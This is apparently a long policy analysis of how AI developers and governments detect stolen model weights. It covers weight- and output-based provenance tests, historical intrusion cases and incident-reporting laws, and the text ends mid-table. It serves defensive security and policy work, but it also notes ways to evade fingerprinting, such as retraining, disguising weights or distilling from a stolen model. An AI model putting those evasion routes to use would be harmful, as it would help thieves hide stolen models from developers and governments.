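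The researchers compared 21 models, which form 210 pairs, and the test identified all 69 related pairs. The p-values for these pairs were about 10^-308 or less, the smallest value the software could represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for the original Llama 2. The test found no match between two models that the team trained on the same data from different random starts.

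A deliberate disguise can defeat this version, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that compares how the units respond to the same text. It still recognised a model after they replaced any one of its 32 main processing blocks with one trained from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee on false alarms, but it worked as intended on 141 unrelated pairs of models.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the tables in which two models store a list of numbers for each token. Their program rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible. If one model descends from the other, the tables already nearly fit, perhaps with some columns in a different order. A score *c* measures how close the best rotation comes to that, and the chance of such a score between unrelated models is at most about

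*n*! × e^(−*c*²/2)

where *n* is the number of values stored for each token. The factor *n*! allows for all the column orders that the program could have chosen. For a model with *n* = 896, *c* has to exceed about 102 before the result means anything.

The researchers gave a model of that size a new vocabulary and an empty token table, then trained it further. After 1.6 billion tokens, *c* was 94.5, and the test found nothing because the new table was not yet fully trained. After 12 billion tokens, *c* was 326 and the p-value was around 10^-20,806. Adding enough random noise to the token table to hide a copy would ruin the model. Noise as large as the values themselves reduced two models almost to guessing on a knowledge test, yet the score stayed above 99% of its maximum.

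In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Zhang and Goldstein also compared five methods for identifying related models on LeaFBench, a collection that includes 149 model versions. At a 1% false positive rate, their own method found every related model, while the other four found 99.2%, 94.3%, 63.4% and 37.4%.

The 63.4% figure came from REEF, which compares the models' internal calculations on the same text instead of their weights. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that this can mislead, because models that learn from similar material come to process it in similar ways, whether or not they share any weights. Seven unrelated models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 on a corrected version of REEF's similarity scale, although under REEF only scores below 0.5 indicate that models are unrelated. One small model resembled an unrelated model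 more than it resembled its own fine-tuned version.

A similarity score may not settle whether a model was copied, as a public dispute in 2025 shows. On 4 July an anonymous author accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), the paper behind the accusation, measured how widely the weights vary in certain parts of each layer and compared the two models' profiles. The correlation was 0.927, according to TMTPost (2025). Huawei's laboratory said the next day that it had developed the model independently, as Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports. The same kind of statistic found 99.2% of related models in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, so the accusation deserved an answer. But a method with a 1% false positive rate sometimes flags unrelated models, so the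 denial could be honest. An honest denial would be much less plausible if a test had given a p-value of 10^-308.

### Testing only the answers

When a company offers a suspect model only through a website or API, the developer can query the model but can't inspect its weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to the suspect, the developer's model and unrelated control models. They count how often each of the other models produces the same next token as the suspect. If the developer's model agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does, the result counts as a match.

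For example, the suspect might agree with the developer's model on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 450. The difference is about 3.1 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. The test applies a stricter threshold when there are more controls, because each extra comparison adds another chance of error.

Across more than 600 models, the test by Nikolić and colleagues found 80–90% of the models derived from another, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. All the models were small, with at most four billion weights. The researchers assumed that whoever copied a model was not trying to hide it, which is a poor assumption about a state. The test can also miss a copy that has been heavily retrained.

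*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses more of each answer. The developer runs the suspect model's answers through its own model and several unrelated ones, recording the probability each model gives to every token. A small neural network then classifies the pattern as closer to the developer's model or to the others. The table shows the share of derived models this method found at a false positive rate of 3%, alongside the share found by the best competing method that relied on the suspect's answers.

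| Original model | Yang and colleagues' method | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 92.6% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.9% | 63.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.2% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2% | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 50.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.7% | 69.3% |

With 20 questions, the method found 88.9% of the models derived from Qwen3-8B, and with only three it found 68.5%. Storing the weights at lower precision made little difference to the match, but fine-tuning weakened it, and merging the model with another weakened it more. The researchers recommend treating a match as supporting evidence rather than proof.

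When a developer checks many models, a false positive rate of 3% can produce more false matches than real ones. If the developer tests 200 services and one of them runs a stolen copy, it should expect about six false matches. Even if the test has a 90% chance of detecting the copy, each match has only about a 13% chance of being correct.

Shared training data also causes false matches. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models the beginnings of 250 factual statements and compared the 20 next tokens each model rated most likely. The overlap averaged 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their originals, but 0.48 between models that shared training data and no weights. With a correction for words that are common everywhere, these averages were 0.33 and 0.35, compared with 0.17 for unrelated models. Leading developers all train on large parts of the public internet, so some resemblance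 between their models is to be expected.

However, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, could tell apart models trained on exactly the same data by the text they produced, even when the models differed only in their random seed. Better tests may therefore eventually distinguish stolen copies from independently trained models that resemble them. For now, a developer can use a model's answers to decide whether to investigate it further, but needs its weights to confirm whether it is a copy.

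### Miqu, a copy recognised in public

In January 2024 someone posted a model called Miqu on the message board 4chan. The Decoder reports that in users' early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest open model from the French developer Mistral, and that on one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4. People began to suspect that it came from Mistral. VentureBeat reports speculation that the company had leaked it deliberately, or that an employee or customer had leaked it.

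Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on 31 January that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model, in a post quoted by TechBriefly (2024). Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The leaked version was compressed and carried a watermark, a mark hidden in a model so that its owner can identify it later. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had helped Mistral recognise the file or trace the customer.

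Zhu and colleagues later confirmed part of Mensch's account by comparing Miqu's weights with those of Llama 2. The p-value was again at the limit of what the software could represent, while an unrelated model of the same size scored 0.571. This shows that Miqu descends from Llama 2, but so do many other models. A developer has to run the test against its private weights to prove that a file is its own.

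The model was recognised quickly because the leaker gave it to thousands of curious people, who could identify it without access to Mistral's logs.

### A thief who publishes nothing

A state that wants a stolen model for intelligence work or weapons research can run it in a closed data centre, where the developer can't compare the model's weights with its own or send the model prompts. Fragments of the model's output might appear in propaganda or in the code of a cyberattack, but investigators wouldn't know the prompts, and people could have edited the output.

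A state could also train a new model on the stolen model's answers and release the new one. Zhu and colleagues' test counts such a model as independent, because its weights have a separate random start. Even a perfect test of weights would therefore find no match, though much of the new model's ability might come from the stolen one.

### Vault 7: a year of silence, ended by the thief

The CIA learned of the largest data loss in its history when WikiLeaks announced on 7 March 2017 that it had the agency's hacking tools, a collection it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen the data about a year earlier, in the spring of 2016. The tools came from the development network of the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the unit that builds them. By October 2017, WikiLeaks had published detailed descriptions of 35 tools.

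The network met all the agency's security requirements at the time, but the agency did not monitor what users did on it or keep a reliable record of server activity. Users shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on portable storage, and old data stayed available indefinitely. The task force also found that the agency had failed to act on warning signs about people with access to secrets.

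Even after seven months, investigators could only estimate that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes had been stolen. The low estimate is less than a fifth of the size of the one-terabyte model used as an example in earlier sections, and the high estimate is 34 times its size.

The investigators used what WikiLeaks published to help work out what it had. They concluded that it had everything from two systems, one for source code and one for internal documents. They had moderate confidence that it did not have the "Gold" folder, which contained the finished versions of the tools, because WikiLeaks was publishing older versions of tools whose newer versions were in Gold. The folder was also better protected, and its size, several terabytes, made it harder to take. This is some evidence that size protects a file, though the investigators were inferring from what had not appeared that WikiLeaks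 did not have the folder.

The task force also wrote that if the thief had worked for a hostile state and published nothing, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on systems of this kind. The judgement is persuasive because the CIA had every reason to avoid such an admission. The agency wrote the report for internal use, but a redacted excerpt later served as evidence in a court case, and Senator Ron Wyden then obtained it from the Department of Justice, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, a statement from his office.

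The CIA's network had far weaker monitoring than a leading AI developer should have, so a similar theft from a developer would be more likely to set off an alarm. But if the alarms failed, the developer, like the CIA, would not know about the theft until somebody revealed it.

### Klaus Fuchs and the decrypted cables

Sometimes a government learns of a theft by reading the thief's messages. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist working on the American atomic bomb project, moved to its Los Alamos laboratory in August 1944. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb without anyone at Los Alamos noticing.

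The United States collected coded Soviet telegrams throughout the war, but its codebreakers could read very little of them until the late 1940s. A telegram from 1944 described a secret scientific paper, and by September 1949 investigators had identified Fuchs, who had written the paper, as the likely source. He confessed in January 1950, and on 1 March a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

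The government lag, counted from June 1945, was about four years and three months. Most of that time went on decryption, since the crucial telegram had been sent about a year before Fuchs handed over the description. Stored messages can expose a theft long after it happens, but only if someone eventually reads them. A state using modern encryption might never make the mistakes that let American codebreakers read Soviet messages.

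By the time investigators identified Fuchs, the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb, on 29 August 1949. A few days after the test, an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the explosion. The dust proved that the Soviet Union had a bomb, but not who had supplied the design. The CIA had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, almost four years later than the actual test. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so it explains only part of that gap. The rest came from underestimating Soviet scientists and industry.

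### When a rival suddenly catches up

A sudden improvement in a rival's AI models is similarly hard to interpret. The rival may have stolen weights, but it may also have found a better training method or bought more chips. Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can produce a similar improvement without anyone breaking into the original developer's network.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had collected billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that distillation significantly shortens development and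 lowers its cost, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the data.

If the agencies are right, rapid progress at any of these companies since late 2024 has an explanation other than stolen weights, which makes a jump in performance weaker evidence of theft. Suppose that, before seeing a rival's new model, analysts put the chance that the rival has stolen weights at 5%, and that a theft would produce a visible jump 80% of the time. If rivals that haven't stolen anything make such jumps only 5% of the time, seeing one raises the chance of theft to 46%. If distillation and ordinary research produce them 40% of the time, the chance rises to less than 10%.

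Distillation requires sending the model questions, so a developer can compare a rival's progress with the number of suspicious questions in the developer's own logs. If the rival improved a great deal and the logs contain few such questions, theft of the weights becomes somewhat more likely. But the NSA, CISA and the FBI describe companies spreading their requests across several providers and using intermediaries that hide who is asking. The missing questions may be in another company's logs, which is one reason the agencies want AI companies to share information.

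A sudden jump in a rival's abilities would be stronger evidence of theft if its model also reproduced unusual abilities or errors of a model the developer had never released. Outsiders could not have distilled a model they couldn't use, although an insider might have leaked its answers or the research behind it. If the rival publishes its weights, the developer can also compare them with its own. A match would almost prove copying. If nothing matched, the developer could largely rule out a lightly modified copy, but not a new model trained with the help of a stolen one.

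A state that uses stolen weights only in secret may produce no visible jump, so the most obvious public sign of theft is least likely to appear when the developer most needs it.

### Chips, messages and defectors

Running a model takes chips, so analysts might look for data centres whose chips have no obvious purpose. Small-scale use would be almost impossible to spot this way. A single server can hold eight chips, and six could produce a billion tokens a day at 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the rate Cankaya and colleagues assumed for a large data centre. That is enough for 1,000 intelligence officers to use a million tokens each per day. A state that used the model for a national research programme might need tens of thousands of chips, which would be easier to notice. Even then, analysts could tell from electricity use and purchase records how much computing was going on, but not which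 model was running.

Intercepted messages can be far more specific. Engineers setting up a stolen model have to discuss its architecture, its faults and the software it needs, and some of those details may be known only inside the company that built it. An analyst who doesn't know them could easily miss what they mean. Similarly, the telegram about Fuchs became useful only when investigators could connect it with a particular paper.

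Defectors can explain what a message means, but they know only what they learned in their jobs. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with documents that exposed Alan Nunn May, another British physicist who was passing atomic secrets to Moscow. Nunn May had given the Soviets uranium samples that summer, only months before he was discovered. Fuchs remained undiscovered for another four years.

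A defector or an agent inside the thief's data centre could also bring out part of the stolen file, which would make the weight tests useful again. Zhang and Goldstein need only the table of tokens to begin their comparison. For a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 8,000 values per token, the table would take up 1.2 gigabytes at one byte per value, about 0.1% of a one-terabyte file. The developer could then establish privately whether the weights were its own, even if the thief had trained the model further.

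## How governments find out

A government may learn of a theft of model weights from the victim, a security firm or cloud provider, its own agencies, an ally, or someone who makes the theft public. Laws that require companies to report incidents speed up only the victim's report, and they have no effect until the victim has noticed the theft. The AI laws of California and New York also don't cover most thefts, because they require companies to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

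The dates in this table show that companies, the US government and the public can learn of the same intrusion at different times. None of the four intrusions is known to have involved model weights.

| Intrusion | Entry | Company learned | US government learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | As early as January 2019 | By mid-December 2020 | By 13 December 2020 | December 2020 |
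| Storm-0558 (Microsoft) | 15 May 2023 or earlier | 16 June 2023 | 15 June 2023 | 11 July 2023 |
| F5 | Late 2023 | 9 August 2025 | By 12 September 2025 | 15 October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | No known report | July 2024 |

### The victim reports it

A government that relies on the victim to report a theft learns of it only after the company has noticed it and decided to tell the government. Google referred Linwei Ding to the FBI a week after it recognised what he had taken.

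F5 is a Seattle company that makes equipment for directing and filtering traffic on large networks. On 9 August 2025 it learned that a state's hackers had been in its systems. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), they had taken part of the source code of its BIG-IP products and information about flaws that F5 was still fixing. People briefed by F5 told Bloomberg that the hackers had got in during late 2023, about 20 months before F5 found out, as Claims Journal (2025) reports. The hackers used the BRICKSTORM malware and did almost nothing for more than a year. One of the people briefed said this was a typical way to wait until a company no longer has the logs from a break-in.

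The filing does not say when F5 first contacted the government. But on 12 September the Department of Justice agreed that F5 could delay the public announcement, so officials knew within 34 days of the discovery. CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor* explains that the department can allow a delay when there is a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

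F5 announced the breach on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it. The same day CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to update their F5 devices within a week. CISA warned in the directive, quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), that the stolen source code could give the hackers a technical advantage. Unless agencies had been warned privately, they had run F5 equipment for two months without knowing that the hackers had read about its unfixed flaws, though F5 knew of no attacks that used them. But the delay let F5 publish its software updates together with the news. An announcement in August might have attracted other hackers before customers had updates to install.

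### A security firm or cloud provider reports it

In 2020 a private security firm, FireEye, uncovered a Russian operation that had reached several US government agencies. Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors networks, as early as January 2019. The service hid a backdoor in genuine copies of Orion and began using it against SolarWinds' customers in early 2020, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. FireEye detected an intruder in its own network in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that someone had tampered with Orion.

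According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, CISA issued an emergency directive on 13 December, and the White House activated a group to coordinate the response three days later. By then about 23 months had passed since the Russians entered SolarWinds, and most of a year since they began attacking its customers.

GAO found that even after the discovery, sharing information between government agencies was "often slow, difficult, and time consuming". It also found that investigators could collect only limited evidence because agencies had kept different amounts of data. If one agency learned of a theft of weights, the agency able to act on it might still have to wait for the information.

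Cloud providers can sometimes see an intrusion across many customers at once. During the SolarWinds affair, Microsoft told several agencies that hackers had breached their systems. AI developers rent computing power from the same few providers, so a provider might notice unusual traffic leaving a developer's machines. But it would have trouble telling a theft from a planned transfer of weights without asking the developer.

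In Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims who learned of an intrusion from an outsider did so a median of 25 days after it began, but that figure covers intrusions by criminals as well as spies. At SolarWinds and NXP, discovery took about two years. Both discoveries depended on the intruders attacking another company, and a thief who wants one developer's weights may have no reason to do that. A security firm hired by the victim to investigate will usually need the victim's permission before it tells the authorities anything.

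### A government agency notices it

In 2023 the US State Department noticed a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service before Microsoft did. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a stolen signing key, a secret code Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a user is genuine. Combined with a flaw in Microsoft's software, the key could open almost any mailbox on the service. The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the report of an official US inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

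The State Department had paid for a premium service that logged access to its mailboxes, and its staff had written their own alarm, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to search the log. On 15 June they noticed unusual access, and the next day the alarm went off several times. The activity could have been normal, and the alarm had been wrong before. Staff rated the event as only moderately serious, but they contacted Microsoft that day and also brought in CISA and the FBI. Because the department shared an alert it couldn't yet explain, Microsoft began investigating ten days before it discovered, on 26 June, that the hackers were using its own key.

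The theft of the key resembles the theft of model weights more closely than the reading of the emails does. Microsoft still had its own copy, so nothing was missing. It recognised the theft 42 days after the first known misuse, on 15 May, but could not establish when or how the hackers had obtained the key. Nine months after the discovery, it was still investigating 46 possible explanations. The hackers, Storm-0558, had also got into Microsoft's documents in 2021. If they took the key then, the theft went undetected for about two years. The misuse may also have begun before 15 May, because logs normally went back only 30 days.

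The State Department could detect the misuse because the hackers used the key against the department itself. If a state ran a stolen model in secret, other governments would have to rely on intelligence such as intercepted messages to find out, and how long that takes varies widely. An agency already watching the thieves might know within hours, but investigators took more than four years to identify Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy.

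*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, urges US intelligence agencies to look for state operations against AI developers and to tell the companies quickly. Telling them quickly may be harder than looking. In the invented case of 2027, the agency knew of the theft on 1 June but didn't tell the developer until 15 October. A real agency might wait as long to protect its source, because a developer that suddenly changed all its passwords would alert the thief that it had been watched.

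### An ally warns, or somebody goes public

An ally can sometimes warn a government while an intrusion is still going on. In 2014 Dutch intelligence officers who had hacked into a Russian group's network saw it attacking the US State Department and alerted the Americans, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018. Few such cases become public, so nobody outside the agencies can say how long a warning usually takes. An ally also has reason to protect its sources, and its warning has to pass through one more government.

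A thief who publishes stolen material chooses when to do so. The CIA's hacking tools were published about a year after they were stolen.

Sometimes the press learns of a breach first. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and stole details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board in April. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), it did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to be an individual without government ties. The *New York Times*, which broke the story in July 2024, reported that OpenAI had not told the FBI either. If the government first heard of the breach from the newspaper, it found out roughly 15 months after OpenAI's staff did.

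OpenAI may have been right that the hacker was not working for a state, but a company can't easily establish that on its own. A spy can pose as an amateur, and a real amateur might sell stolen material to a state. The FBI might have recognised the hacker's methods from another case. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that a state such as China could have got into the forum just as easily. F5 also kept its breach from the public, but the government knew for at least the last 33 of those 67 days.

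### What the law requires

Six laws and codes bear on when an AI developer has to report stolen weights.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Must they report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | A finding, or facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | No |
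| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | State emergency management agency and attorney general | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Apparently not |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Awareness that the company's model was involved | 5 days | Yes, on the most natural reading |
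| US securities rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | The public, through the SEC | The company's decision that the incident is material | 4 business days | Yes, if material |
| US critical-infrastructure reporting rule | Larger companies in critical sectors | CISA | Reasonable belief | 72 hours, once a final rule is in force | Probably |

The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

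### Stolen weights under the state laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it counts unauthorised copying of model weights as one only if the copying "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovered a theft by China or Russia would therefore have no duty under this law to tell anyone, unless it also knew that someone had died or been hurt as a result.

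Two other parts of the law don't help. One covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than a billion dollars in lost property, but the loss has to result from something a model does, such as helping to make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. Stealing the weights doesn't meet this definition, whatever they are worth. The other sets a 24-hour limit for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

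Late amendments added the injury condition to California's bill, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes. New York's law was broader at first. When the state legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the theft of model weights counted as a safety incident if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the National Law Review. A theft by a hostile state would probably have met that test. An amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that wording with California's, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the final law keeps the injury condition.

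The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the 72-hour limit as an advantage over California's 15 days. The shorter limit does help with incidents the law covers, but the earlier wording would have helped far more with a theft of weights that has hurt nobody.

Illinois appears to have made the same choice. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the final vote contains the injury condition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted law's core requirements as substantially the same as California's and New York's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the 72 hours start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred.

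The condition is especially unhelpful when the thief is a state. Suppose a developer discovers a theft within a week, and two years later someone dies in a cyberattack that the thief planned with the stolen model. The developer's reporting deadline would start running only when it connected the death with the theft. It might never make that connection, because a state would have good reason to hide which model it had used.

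Developers could fill the gap by promising to report every theft of weights to a federal agency. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents, so a developer that put the promise in its framework would have to keep it. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to follow its own framework.

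### Europe, investors and critical infrastructure

The EU's code of practice is the clearest of the six on stolen weights. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the copying of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which companies must report within five days of becoming aware of their model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, even if nobody has been hurt.

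But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still report serious incidents without undue delay under the EU's AI Act, but the Act defines these by their harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, so a company that wanted to stay silent might argue that a theft with no visible harm falls outside both. That argument is weak because the code specifically mentions stolen weights, but Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open. Reporting a theft to the EU also doesn't inform the US government, whose agencies are the most able to respond to a theft from an American company.

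The US securities rules apply whether or not an incident causes injury. Their four-day disclosure deadline runs from when a company decides that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. F5 discovered its intruders on 9 August 2025 and on 12 September obtained permission to delay publication. If it met the deadline, it can't have decided that the breach was material before 8 September, a month after the discovery. The rules don't apply to private companies. Anthropic has filed to go public, so they would cover it once its shares are trading.

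The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 comes closest to the reporting law a government would want. Once a final rule takes effect, covered companies will have to report substantial losses of confidentiality, which would probably include stolen weights, to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and in 2025 delayed the final version until May 2026. The proposal would cover larger companies in 16 critical sectors, including information technology. The Cipher Brief article suggests making AI and advanced computing a separate critical sector, which would remove any doubt about whether AI developers belong to one.

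### Why a short deadline saves so little

Every one of these clocks starts after the victim has noticed something. If the victim is the government's only source, then:

government lag = detection lag + time taken to report

Suppose a theft goes undetected for 122 days, Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage. With a 72-hour reporting deadline, the government would learn of it by day 125.

| Detection lag | Report within 72 hours | Within 5 days | Within 15 days |
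|---|---|---|---|
| 122 days (espionage median) | 125 days | 127 days | 137 days |
| 241 days (Google and Ding) | 244 days | 246 days | 256 days |
| 393 days (BRICKSTORM average) | 396 days | 398 days | 408 days |

Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours saves 12 days. Shortening a developer's detection lag by a tenth would save 12 days in the top row of the table and 39 in the bottom row. Under the state laws, the report may also take longer to reach the federal government, because it goes to a state office. All three states allow that office to pass the information on, but none requires it to.

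A reporting deadline doesn't help with thefts that the victim never recognises, so the other routes could matter as much as the law. In an invented example, the chance that each source has told the government of a theft by day 125 is 25% for the victim, 10% for a security firm or cloud provider, 20% for an intelligence agency and 5% for an ally. If these chances are independent, the government has a 49% chance of knowing by then, or 32% without any report from the victim. A government that wants to know sooner therefore has reason to work on the other routes as well as on reporting rules.

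Lawmakers could also require developers to report an intrusion before they know whether weights were stolen. In the invented case of 2027, the developer confirmed an intrusion on 3 May, 55 days after the copying ended, but didn't recognise the theft until 30 November. A 72-hour duty to report stolen weights would have produced a report by 3 December, for a government lag of 269 days. If the duty had covered any confirmed intruder who could have reached the weights, the government would have had a report by 6 May, after 58 days.

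The May report would not have mentioned a theft. But when the intelligence agency intercepted messages about a stolen model on 1 June, it would already have known of a recent intrusion at the developer and could have compared the messages with it. The earlier trigger brings the report forward by 211 days, far more than any change to the reporting deadline would.

### What companies share voluntarily

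A company that cooperates voluntarily can warn the government as soon as it has an unexplained alert, just as the State Department warned Microsoft about one. The government might then know of a suspected theft before the company recognises it.

Governments have some channels for learning of a theft from developers. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a congressional subcommittee in June that many leading developers have voluntary arrangements with the US government, including with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have all joined its agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement could help a developer learn that the same intruder had attacked a competitor,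 but it doesn't oblige anyone to tell a government.

The White House accord of September 2026 is another set of voluntary commitments. Under its first deadlines, which Reuters reported on 3 December, six companies must set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor who examined a developer's logs might find signs of a theft, but such audits do not replace a duty to report one.

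Companies have several reasons not to disclose incidents. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when an agency might have to publish information that a company has given it voluntarily. A developer's lawyers may advise silence if they can't tell whether describing a stolen model to a competitor's security team would break the law. Bad publicity is also expensive. F5's shares fell by more than 10% the day after its announcement, according to Claims Journal. Managers may also sincerely believe an incident is too minor to report, as OpenAI's decision in 2023 suggests.

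Meserole would rather strengthen the existing channels than create new ones, because people already trust them and they can start work sooner. He has an interest in this view, since his organisation runs one of those channels and leading developers support it. He is probably right about speed, but voluntary channels work worst in the cases that would embarrass a company most, and the theft of its best model would be one of those cases.

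The Cipher Brief article proposes that AI companies share threat information through a dedicated centre, as companies in other industries already do. It also proposes that intelligence agencies give developers classified briefings. Briefings could shorten the detection lag as well as the government lag, because a developer that knows which addresses a hostile intelligence service uses can search its old logs for them.

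### The case against broad duties

One objection is that early reports will often be wrong. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft published a probable explanation in September 2023 of how Storm-0558 had obtained the key, soon realised it was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024. Microsoft made this mistake after more than two months, so a company with only 72 hours will sometimes do worse.

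But an early report doesn't have to explain much. The three states ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, and they accept corrections later. Companies that follow the EU code can note which facts are still missing, and they update unresolved reports at least every four weeks. Microsoft's mistake mattered because it was public and went uncorrected for six months. The same mistake would do little harm in a confidential report to an agency that expects corrections.

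Too many reports could be a bigger problem. The narrow alarm on weight files described earlier produces about 73 false alerts a year. If six developers each had to report every alert, an agency would receive about 438 false reports a year and might start to treat all reports as routine. Meserole asks that channels favour "signal" over volume for this reason. Requiring developers to report only confirmed intrusions would avoid most of these false reports.

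Sensitive details could also leak. A full account of a theft describes how the thief got past the developer's defences, and hackers also target government offices. Storm-0558 read email at the State and Commerce Departments, and a report under the state laws could end up with three state governments. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, which keeps the reports from journalists and competitors but doesn't protect them from hackers.

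It would be safer to send a brief first notice to one federal agency and keep the technical details on a classified network. The state laws already allow this, because each lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's own, although New York would still require a copy of every report.

Liability is the strongest objection. Investors or customers could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit, and a company that expects this has a reason not to investigate closely. If the reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident, the company can also postpone its duty to report by not investigating. The EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and New York's law does not let private parties sue under it, but neither provision prevents lawsuits under other laws.

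New York and Illinois partly address the temptation not to investigate, because their reporting deadlines start running once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it has avoided drawing that conclusion. A company may also have lost or overwritten the relevant information by the time it becomes aware of an incident, so the EU code asks companies to document such information in advance and keep it for at least five years. A company that must keep these records has less to gain from not investigating, because investigators may find the evidence later.

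These objections are good reasons to keep a reporting duty narrow and confidential, but much weaker reasons to wait until someone is hurt. A rule could require developers to tell one federal agency, in confidence, about any confirmed intruder who could have reached frontier weights. It would produce few reports and reveal little, and in a case like the one in 2027 the agency would find out months earlier.

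## What can still be done at each delay

A government that learns of a theft within hours may be able to help stop it. After four months it can't, and the logs that would show how the thief got in may have expired. It can still prepare for attacks that use the stolen model, as long as the model is better than anything the thief could get without stealing. Leading models are currently about six months ahead of the best downloadable ones, so a government that takes four months to find out has roughly two months left to prepare.

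### Six kinds of response

The table lists the main responses by how soon they lose most of their value.

| Response | Most useful within | Who acts | What they must know first |
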